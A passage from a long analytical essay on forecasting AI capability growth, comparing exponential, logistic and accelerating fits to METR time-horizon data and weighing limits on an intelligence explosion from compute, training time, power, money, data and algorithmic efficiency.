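Biased counts are the easiest problem to correct, because health agencies can measure how late reports usually arrive. But a correction can introduce a new error. Nishiura describes Japanese forecasters who multiplied reported HIV infections by 5.1, because only about a fifth of AIDS patients had known they were infected before they fell ill. That fraction did not apply to everyone with the virus. The forecasters also assumed that infections would grow linearly, and their AIDS forecasts were much too high.

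A forecast that assumes a symmetric curve tends to fail soon after the predicted peak, as IHME's did within weeks. Assuming a fixed ceiling is more dangerous because the ceiling can stay still for decades before it moves. In 2005, thirty-five years of declining US oil production seemed to confirm Hubbert's curve, and nothing in the production figures showed that shale would reverse the decline.

People's reactions to an epidemic can make forecasts too high or too low. Fear of Ebola slowed its growth below what the models predicted, while caution about COVID-19 made herd immunity look closer than it was. Near the threshold, as in Castro and colleagues' lockdown model, a small change in behaviour can determine whether the epidemic peaks at all.

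### What the better forecasts had in common

As with population, the forecasts that proved accurate covered little growth. Cumulative US oil production nearly doubled between Hubbert's talk and the 1970 peak, and the CDC's accurate Ebola estimates also covered less than one doubling.

Besides the curve, Hubbert had geologists' estimates of the oil in the ground, and the users of back-calculation had blood tests that showed how many people already carried the virus. Neither source was precise, but the blood tests were accurate enough in 1990 to rule out a total of 200,000 AIDS cases.

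## Growth curves fitted to AI capability data

AI forecasters have no equivalent of Hubbert's geological surveys or the blood tests for HIV, so most of them extend a fitted curve. They extend METR's most often.

### From seven months to less than four

METR published its first trend in March 2025, finding that the time horizon of the best AI models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from about two seconds for GPT-2 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An exponential fitted these data much better than the straight line or the hyperbola that METR also tried.

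Growth has since been faster. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025. METR (2026) then switched to a larger set of tasks and found even shorter doubling times. The latest figure, 3.6 months, comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

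| Published | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months |
| August 2025 | 2025 only | 135 days |
| January 2026 | 2023 onwards | 131 days (107–161) |
| January 2026 | 2024 onwards | 89 days |
| November 2026 | recent public models, new tasks | 3.6 months, or about 110 days |

Shortening the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 months raises the horizon's annual growth from 3.3-fold to tenfold. This is a large acceleration, but explosive growth requires the doubling time to keep shrinking, and recent estimates show no clear trend. The rise in the estimated doubling time from 89 to 110 days isn't good evidence of a slowdown either, because the two estimates use different tasks.

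The choice of tasks can greatly change an estimated growth rate. GPT-5's time horizon was 26 times that of the original GPT-4 on METR's old tasks and 61 times on the January tasks. The new tasks lowered GPT-4's estimate by 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. This made the fitted trend steeper and helped cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

### A ceiling of three and a half hours

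Ge and colleagues, who proved the theorem about products of S-curves, also fitted a single S-curve to METR's figures. They used 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and the equation

h = γ/(1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

where h is the time horizon, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The inflection point came out at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared. The mean squared error was 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential.

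A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. On METR's old tasks, the best model had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 (OpenAI's o3) and 109 minutes in July (xAI's Grok 4), which suggests about 103 minutes at the inflection point in early June. The ceiling is therefore a little over 200 minutes.

The S-curve's much smaller error is not decisive, because it depends on particular models. The next table compares METR's measurements with both curves. The fitted values are approximate because they come from refitting the curves to METR's figures.

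| Model | Measured | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds | 1.5 seconds | under 0.001 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 4.4 minutes | 14 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 56 minutes | 51 minutes | 62 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 minutes | 91 minutes | 128 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 173 minutes | 130 minutes | 164 minutes |

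The S-curve misses GPT-4 by a factor of more than 20, but the error is only five minutes and adds about 27 to the sum of squared errors. The exponential misses GPT-5 by a factor of 1.5, an error of 47 minutes that adds about 2,200. When errors are measured in raw minutes, the four newest models account for roughly 95% of the exponential's total, and the S-curve can miss the first four years almost completely with little effect on its total.

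METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, where a miss by a factor of two counts the same for every model. That seems the better choice. METR's error range is 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4 and 81 to 411 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Both measurements are uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction, so they should get about equal weight. Ge and colleagues say that the comparison isn't fair, since the two fits minimise different errors.

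The exponential also underestimated the four newest models, which were all above the old seven-month trend, whereas a plateau would tend to put them below it. The S-curve fitted them better largely because it could rise more steeply, and an accelerating curve that never levelled off could have done the same.

Later models give a better test of the fitted ceiling. On the same older tasks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 289 minutes, about 40% above the ceiling. The range for that estimate was 110 to 1,268 minutes, which includes the ceiling, so this one model doesn't show that the ceiling is wrong. Ge and colleagues' data end one model before Opus 4.5, although METR had posted a result for it seven weeks before the date on their paper.

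Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, with a horizon of about 12 hours and a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR measured it on the January tasks, which tend to give recent models longer horizons. Among the remeasured models, GPT-5 had the largest increase, at 55%. Raising the fitted ceiling by 55% gives 5.3 hours, the bottom of the range for Opus 4.6. By November the best public models were at 27 hours, eight times the original ceiling. The tasks had changed again, but not enough to reconcile that figure with a plateau.

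The old exponential was too low as well. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a year of seven-month doublings gives less than ten hours.

Ge and colleagues also fitted a two-part model, in which reasoning multiplies the base model's ability. This model places the inflection point for reasoning later, on 6 June 2026, and its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 before levelling off. METR's November results show no levelling off, though they cover only a few months after the forecasts diverge.

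The paper aims to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to offer a rigorous forecast of its own, and it calls continued exponential growth plausible. Its case for fragility is stronger than its fitted curve. METR rejects a logistic partly because growth in the time horizon hasn't slowed, but early growth on a logistic barely slows either. METR's stronger reason is that early data provide little information about a ceiling. This makes any fitted ceiling unreliable, including the paper's, but it doesn't show that there is no ceiling.

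Sandberg and colleagues found in simulations that logistic fits to a rising curve tend to put the inflection point close to the present. This fit put it less than six months before the last model in the data, which is another reason for doubt.

### Eight curves, none with a ceiling

Ge and colleagues tested their curves only against the data used to fit them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested curves on models not used in the fitting. It fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. On the logarithm of the time horizon, a straight line means that the horizon itself grows exponentially, and an exponential curve means that its growth rate also grows exponentially.

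Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earlier models, predicted the next six months, added one more observation and repeated the process. It then removed single observations or short stretches of data to see whether the ranking changed.

Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures. For these, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best, showing no acceleration.

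This pattern fits step-wise growth well. A break at about the time companies began training models to reason describes the data best, whereas a hyperbola would steepen continuously. The break could reflect a new method in the steep part of its S-curve or a permanent change to a faster exponential, and we can't tell which until we see whether the method's gains level off.

These results don't rule out the hyperbola. On any single measure, several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines, and Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate. The two-line model also relies on hindsight, because nobody could have drawn the second line before the first reasoning models appeared. Knowing when that break came doesn't help predict when the next one will come.

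None of the eight curves levels off. Leaving out curves that do was sensible, since Epoch AI was asking whether progress had accelerated, but it means a logistic curve could not have come out as the best fit whatever the data looked like. The test therefore can't show how close the reasoning step is to its ceiling.

WeirdML showed no detected acceleration, which may help explain why progress on the three other measures sped up. In WeirdML, models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, hasn't focused on these conditions. The three measures that sped up mostly test programming and mathematics, where training is easier because a computer can check the answers. If AI were already making all AI research much faster, progress on WeirdML should probably have sped up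 too. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real acceleration.

Fits like these can show that progress sped up without showing why. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's recent models are improving about twice as fast as earlier ones. The estimate is based partly on internal evidence about the cause.

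### Curves that keep accelerating

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Lifland and colleagues' timelines, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. Its best-known curve is an accelerating fit to METR's data, in which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the group has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

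Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time. The time needed for n doublings is

4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 40 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

Ten doublings, from one hour to about 1,000, take 26 months on the accelerating curve and 40 months at a steady pace. The accelerating curve reaches infinity by month 40. The first three doublings take 10.8 months on the accelerating curve and 12 on the steady one. To tell the curves apart, a forecaster with a year of data would have to detect a difference of five weeks in a record where the best model changes only every month or two.

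The *AI 2027* curve was steep enough for critics to test it sooner. In August 2025, METR measured GPT-5's 80% time horizon, the length of task it completes four times out of five, at 25 minutes. A commenter on *tdo's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the accelerating curve reached four hours by the end of the year, so staying on it would have required a nearly tenfold improvement in under five months. The commenter called this strong evidence against the accelerating model.

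It was strong evidence against that particular curve. Accelerating growth in general is much harder to refute, because a forecaster can make the acceleration start later or more gently. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, instead of 10% less, the singularity comes after 80 months and the first three doublings take 11.4 months. In the first year, the accelerating curve would differ from an exponential by less than three weeks. Forecasters can keep refitting explosive curves, just as refitting kept Pearl and Reed's logistic in use for twenty years.

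### How a time horizon becomes infinite

A better reason to expect an accelerating time horizon has little to do with recursive self-improvement. Ord warns that the kind of growth a trend appears to show depends on the scale used to measure it, and that a time horizon can go to infinity when reliability only reaches 100%.

Suppose a model has the same small chance e of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. It completes a task of t minutes with probability (1 − e)^t. Its time horizon is the t at which this equals one half:

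t = ln 2/(−ln(1 − e)) ≈ 0.69/e

Halving the error rate doubles the horizon. If researchers reduced the error rate by 0.1 percentage points every year, it would fall from 1% a minute to zero in ten years.

| Year | Error rate per minute | Success on one-hour tasks | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 55% | 1.1 hours |
| 5 | 0.5% | 74% | 2.3 hours |
| 8 | 0.2% | 89% | 5.8 hours |
| 9 | 0.1% | 94% | 11.6 hours |
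| 10 | 0 | 100% | infinite |

The error rate falls in a straight line, and success on one-hour tasks rises fairly steadily. The time horizon follows the same hyperbola as in the opening comparison of the three equations, with its singularity in year 10, even though the research did not speed up. The model in year 10 makes no mistakes, but it isn't necessarily more inventive than the model in year 9.

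Taking the logarithm, which turns an exponential into a straight line, doesn't help in this case, because the logarithm of infinity is still infinite.

Real models don't fail at a constant rate. GPT-5 always solved some two-hour tasks and never solved others, so its failures depend heavily on the task. The constant-rate example still shows that an accelerating time horizon is weak evidence of feedback, since steady improvement in reliability could produce the same acceleration.

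Task length raises a similar problem. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, argues that few projects are truly a year long. A team can split a month of software work into parts and do them in parallel, though debugging one failing test is hard to divide. If AI could split work the same way, a model that reliably managed 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, and its horizon would jump without a matching jump in ability. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks this probably won't work completely, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself be a two-month task, but it could work for a surprisingly large class of software projects.

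### Diminishing returns, depending on the axis

By contrast, the author and investor Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that returns are diminishing sharply despite impressive numbers, and that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources. Naam still expects AI to progress very quickly by the standards of other technologies, but estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

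Whether returns diminish depends partly on the measure used. If each tenfold increase in resources adds 15 points to a model's ECI and multiplies its time horizon by ten, returns diminish when measured by ECI but stay constant when measured by time horizon.

| Resources | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 1 hour |
| 10 | 145 | 10 hours |
| 100 | 160 | 100 hours |

The two columns describe the same models, but returns diminish severely in ECI points and are constant in hours. The second 15 points require ten times the resources of the first 15, while each unit of resources adds one hour. Neither is the true scale, and the value of the last 90 hours depends on the work.

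*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) described the underlying problem nearly two months before Naam's essay. Claims that AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall need a scale on which every unit is the same amount of improvement, just as every degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but a small increase in score may reflect a large gain in ability or almost none.

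The ECI's arbitrary unit weakens arguments about diminishing returns and about acceleration equally, but it does less damage to Naam's claim about the strength of the loop. In a calculation like Cunningham and colleagues', the ECI only links the efficiency of AI to the amount of research effort, so the unit cancels out. They found a loop within a factor of two of the threshold, much closer than Naam's factor of five to ten. That difference comes from uncertain estimates of how much AI helps researchers and how fast efficiency has grown, not from the choice of unit.

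*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November Naam turned to data on tasks that companies gave their models in practice. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon for these tasks was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. The *AI 2027* curve was more than 100 times too high, and that gap had roughly tripled since June.

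A constant gap between performance on METR's tasks and on real work would lower the line on a log plot without changing its slope. A growing gap could mean that ability at real work is improving more slowly than the accelerating curve assumes. It could also arise because people give better models harder jobs, so the success rate on assigned work can stay flat while ability rises. METR's tasks don't change in response to the model, which is their main advantage over records of assigned work.

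### How much the recent points can bear

METR's measurements are least precise for the newest models, which matter most for telling the curves apart. The table gives the 50% horizon on the tasks METR introduced in January 2026.

| Model | Time horizon | 95% range | Top of range divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hours | 0.5–1.8 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 | 4.1 |
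| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 | 12 |

The range for Opus 4.6 covers 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the current rate. That range could include both a model on the old seven-month trend and a model well along an accelerating curve.

The ranges widen because METR ran short of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, METR has very little evidence for estimating the length at which it would start to fail. METR has since called readings above 16 hours on these tasks unreliable. The new tasks in the November report extend the range of task lengths, but according to Faisal most of their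 human times are estimates too.

Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to extrapolate from such data. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. After one noisy reading for Opus 4.6, Cotra judged this much too conservative and raised the guess by a factor of four, to more than 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is far closer to the first forecast, but it comes from harder tasks, so it isn't a fair test of either number.

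The doubling time is much more robust than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for errors in the human times, which METR treats as exact. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, and including people's failed attempts would raise them by 28–47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Multiplying all the horizons by the same factor shifts the line on a log plot without changing its slope, which determines the doubling time.

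If METR's more skilled testers worked on the harder tasks, those tasks would seem shorter than they are. The newest models' horizons would then be too low relative to those of older models, making the slope too shallow. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

Nguyen and Fithian examined a different assumption, that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They let this relationship curve, using METR's results for 26 AI models, and checked their predictions on groups of tasks left out of the fit. Their two statistical models beat the standard method on all 12 measures of accuracy. With these models, they found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30.

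Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to METR's original horizons on a log scale, and matched them more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general software ability than of task length. The trend is still a straight line under this reading, and they don't dispute that it is exponential. But if the vertical axis is an ability score, a straight line means steady gains in that score, and calling the growth exponential depends on a non-uniform conversion of the score into hours.

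None of these fits covers tasks that require judgment. METR's November report added such tasks, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results. In one task, AI models designed new tests for METR's researchers to use. The staff found none of them useful, though the newest models were "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Choosing a research direction also requires judgment, so the part of AI research that may matter most for the feedback loop has no growth curve yet.

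## Which measurements bound the ceiling

Growth curves alone can't locate a ceiling for AI, but we can measure some of the inputs to AI research, such as chips, electricity, money and time. A shortage of any of them could limit how far or how fast AI improves AI.

A limit on AI can cap the level of capability, cap the speed at which capability rises, or only delay the rise. A forecaster who mistakes a cap on speed for a cap on level will wrongly predict a plateau.

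### Compute for experiments

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes computing power, or compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training runs of released models. If AI supplied a million extra researchers tomorrow, they would have to share the same chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls this the best objection to an explosion driven by software alone.

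The strength of the objection depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Taxis and taxi drivers are strong complements, since extra cars carry no more passengers without extra drivers.

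Either case is plausible for AI research. One well-designed experiment may make ten careless ones unnecessary, so thought can replace compute. But some ideas can be shown to work only in a large training run, and even a brilliant researcher has to wait for it to finish.

Economists often combine the two inputs into a single measure of research effort, F:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

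K is compute, L is labour, and γ is the weight on compute. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^γ L^(1−γ). The table shows how research effort changes when labour multiplies and compute stays fixed, with γ at one half.

| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 1,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no limit |
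| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | no limit |

If compute and labour are complements, even unlimited labour raises research effort only by a fixed factor, but that factor can be 2 or 32. *Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* reports that people in this debate generally take the two to be complements but disagree about how strongly. The cap limits the speed of research, not capability. Research continues at the maximum rate that compute supports, and slows only as ideas get harder to find.

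Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this to derive when software progress alone can become explosive. In Jones's equation, λ reflects how well extra researchers add to progress, and β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. If labour and compute are substitutes, the condition is λ > β, as before. At σ = 1, it is (1 − γ)λ > β. If labour and compute are complements, β must be negative, which means that each discovery makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

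They then estimated σ from how companies' purchases changed with prices. Their data are 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The first version of their model uses raw compute and gives σ = 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. The second replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models, and gives σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make compute and labour perfect complements.

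The two versions give different results because a unit of compute got cheaper while an experiment at the frontier got more expensive. If the price of compute falls to a tenth and the largest models come to need 100 times as much of it, a frontier experiment costs ten times as much as before. Over the period, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute. The first version uses the price of a unit of compute, so the growing share means companies were buying more of something that had become cheap, as people do with substitutes. In the second version, the price is that of a frontier experiment, and companies were spending more on it even though it had become expensive, as people do when nothing else will replace it.

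One piece of evidence favours the second version. Adding the size of training runs to the regression changed the estimate of σ, which should have stayed the same if raw compute were the right measure. But the data for the second version are poor. Whitfill and Wu had no record of research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, they were estimating the effect of an input, the number of possible frontier experiments, that never varied in their data.

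The 90% figure implies that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs, not a third as much. A wrong ratio would bias the estimates only if the ratio changed over time.

The first version isn't robust either. With data from 2020 onwards, its estimate falls to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, it fell to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1 under which labour and compute are complements. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of each.

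Even if the supply of chips does cap progress, that cap could rise. If researchers can predict how an idea will work in a large model from a run a thousandth of the size, the same chips allow a thousand times as many useful experiments. AI that predicts these results better than people do would raise the cap without new hardware.

Compute could also limit the level of capability, because some algorithms pay off only in large models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that software and compute have grown together, so gains credited to better software may have depended on more compute. That would make estimates of the returns to research too high. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms for initial training improved 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In an extreme model that they use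 as an illustration, capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling A changes nothing until T rises too. In this model, AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would soon reach a plateau, however many good algorithms they found.

### Steps that cannot be hurried

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up part of a job has limited value if the rest takes as long as before. If a share f of the work can't be sped up and the rest goes s times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

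1/(f + (1 − f)/s)

Suppose f is 20%. Making everything else ten times faster speeds up the whole by 3.6, and making it a hundred times faster speeds it up by 4.8. The gain can never exceed a factor of five. In a six-month development cycle, the fixed part takes about five weeks, and the cycle will still take five weeks if AI does everything else instantly. (With f at one half, this is the σ = 0.5 row in the table above, with labour as the part that speeds up.)

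In AI development, training is the most obvious candidate for the fixed part. In their 2025 report on a software explosion, Eth and Davidson note that training an AI system from scratch takes months, but they think workarounds could keep the feedback going. Ord describes one of their examples, in which an AI makes the next training run more efficient and therefore shorter. If AI halves the compute needed for a three-month run, the same chips can finish it in six weeks.

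A company could instead keep the run at three months and train a model with twice the compute. So far, companies have generally preferred bigger models. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A race to release the next model first might change that preference.

Some steps are harder to shorten. Genewein and colleagues point out that AI researchers running at superhuman speed would still have to wait for their experiments, which tend to get larger. Making better chips involves physical processes that more thinking can't speed up.

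The quantity to watch is generation time, the time from one AI model to the successor it helped to build. Release dates give a rough idea of it. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later. It launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a test of GPT-6.2 Astra dated 17 November, at most four and a half months later.

Successive releases may share the same initial training, so a full cycle can take longer than the gap between them. But a company can also use a model in its own research well before releasing it, which makes the cycle shorter than the release dates suggest. Burtsev assumes the half-year delay. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, separately for initial training and for the reinforcement learning that follows. Singular growth would need those times to shrink towards zero, so if the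 shortest time stopped falling, that would be evidence against it.

Amdahl's law caps the speed of AI progress, but the cap may not be very restrictive. At five times the current speed, the time horizon would double about every three weeks instead of every 3.6 months. The cap can also rise, because once training takes up most of the cycle, companies gain most from shortening training. Cutting the fixed part from 20% of the original cycle to 10% raises the cap from fivefold to tenfold.

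### Power, chips and money

Chips, electricity and money limit how much compute AI developers can use, and all three are still growing quickly. Epoch AI's figures from November 2026 show that AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. The capacity to run AI agents grew faster, 4.6-fold, because it also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. A forecaster who counts only arithmetic operations would therefore underestimate the growth in the number of AI agents that could do research.

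Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the units of text that AI models process, grows about tenfold a year, while supply grows three- to fourfold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, and that the industry still wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand.

Funding may limit AI progress before a shortage of ideas does. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, and that spending is growing fourfold a year. Four more years at that rate would bring the annual total to about $10 trillion, roughly a third of current US output. Growth in spending must slow well before then, unless AI makes the economy much larger. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that producing compute much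 faster would require dramatic economic changes, because capital spending across the AI industry is already approaching $1 trillion a year. But as its title suggests, a leading company could still expand for a while by taking over chips that others use now.

Construction adds delays, since a large data centre usually takes a year or more to build and a new chip factory takes several years. Local opposition can stop a project altogether. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 data centre projects that developers cancelled in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

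In Burtsev's model, compute shortages only cause delay. If the world has eight times the compute AGI needs when the software for AGI is ready, infrastructure continues to exceed what the software requires from then on. If the world has only three quarters of what AGI needs, the shortage delays AGI itself.

Burtsev's figure of 16 years for a fiftyfold increase in compute assumes growth of 25% a year, which looks pessimistic at present. At the recent rate of 2.6-fold a year, the increase would take about four years.

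### When a fixed supply rules out infinity

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) shows when limited resources guarantee that capability, I, won't become infinite at a finite date. If physical limits keep dI/dt below some function a(I), and the integral of 1/a(I) up to infinity is infinite, then I stays finite at every date, because even the fastest growth the limits allow would take forever to reach infinity. This result uses Ord's blow-up condition to rule out a blow-up.

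A power cap alone does not always meet this condition. Suppose a company has a fixed electricity supply P, and each unit of improvement costs e joules:

dI/dt = P/e

If e, the energy needed per unit of improvement, stays the same, capability I can only grow linearly on a fixed supply of electricity. If more capable AI finds ways to improve with less energy and e falls in proportion to 1/I, capability grows exponentially but remains finite at any given time. If e falls in proportion to 1/I², growth is hyperbolic, and capability reaches infinity in finite time on the same supply. The cap on electricity therefore rules out a singularity only if something stops e from falling that fast.

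Landauer's principle in physics sets such a limit. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A data centre using one gigawatt can therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second. If every improvement requires some minimum number of erasures, a fixed power supply caps dI/dt, and capability can't become infinite.

Landauer's limit is a hard bound on ordinary computers, but present technology is far from reaching it. A one-gigawatt data centre today performs around 10²¹ arithmetic operations a second. Even if each operation needs several thousand bit erasures, chips could become about 100,000 times more efficient before reaching the limit. Growth could therefore be explosive for a long time without breaking any physical law.

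Jafari and colleagues also propose watching the slope of log dI/dt against log I, which is the returns exponent, as a warning sign of runaway growth. For the reason Ord gives, a measured slope can't rule out a singularity, though a physical limit can. Jafari and colleagues claim that the slope stays the same under a wide range of changes to the capability scale. That can't be right in general, because taking the logarithm of an exponentially growing measure changes the slope from 1 to 0.

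Governments could also impose limits deliberately. Jafari and colleagues show how power caps could keep growth within chosen bounds. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research it does per unit of compute, and argues that a government wanting to slow progress should target the second. Its model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute for their experiments, so it can't be used to estimate how well a limit on experiments would work.

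### Data and feedback

Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that AI developers could run out of human-written text this decade, because the demand for data to train larger models is growing faster than people can write new text. Models can generate more text, but repeatedly training them on unselected output can make them worse.

A better method is to use extra compute to find good answers, then train the next model on them. DeepMind's AlphaZero did this by playing against itself, and reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. Genewein and colleagues conclude that a shortage of human data may slow progress without stopping it.

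AlphaZero could learn from its own games because the rules determine who won. A computer can also check a formal proof or run a program against tests, but it can't easily check whether a research plan is promising or a legal argument is fair. Ord notes that much recent progress has relied on reinforcement learning with answers a computer can verify, and that performance may plateau where no such answers exist. Genewein and colleagues call a broader version of this the evaluation problem. Self-improvement needs feedback that stays reliable after AI becomes better than its human judges, and nobody yet knows how to provide that for general intelligence.

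Poor feedback would cap some skills while others kept improving. Within AI research, it's much easier to check whether a model runs faster than whether a new architecture is better. AI may therefore make fast progress on tasks where gains soon reach a limit. For example, Cunningham and colleagues point out that low-level code using 50% of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as efficient.

Recent evidence suggests that models do worse on work that is hard to check. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees, though Fable and Astra have the highest scores on its capabilities index. One test can't show a ceiling. METR's staff also saw clear improvement over a year on the test-design task, although models still fell short. Better evidence for a ceiling would be several generations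 of models that kept improving on tasks with checkable answers but stopped improving on tasks that are hard to check.

A more speculative limit is the "abstraction barrier", the idea that AI trained on human concepts can't form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues doubt that a model trained only on science from before Newton could arrive at general relativity. If they are right, AI would have to discover new concepts through experiments in the physical world, and progress would slow to the speed of those experiments.

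AI's recent results in mathematics don't settle this. AI agents have proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, which no human had managed. But mathematicians had already defined the problem, and a computer could check the proof.

### How much better can the algorithms get?

Even with fixed chips and data, AI could improve by using them more efficiently. The human brain shows that more efficient learning is physically possible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that language models are very roughly 100,000 times less efficient than people, based on how much computation a brain has done by adulthood, and expects the upper limit on efficiency to be far above the brain's. Software would close that gap in about ten and a half years if efficiency tripled every year, the rate Cunningham and colleagues use, or in five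 years if it grew tenfold every year.

The comparison is loose. Evolution gave the brain a useful structure before birth, and the calculation leaves out the resources that took. Nobody knows whether silicon chips can copy the way the brain learns. The yearly gains are uncertain too. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

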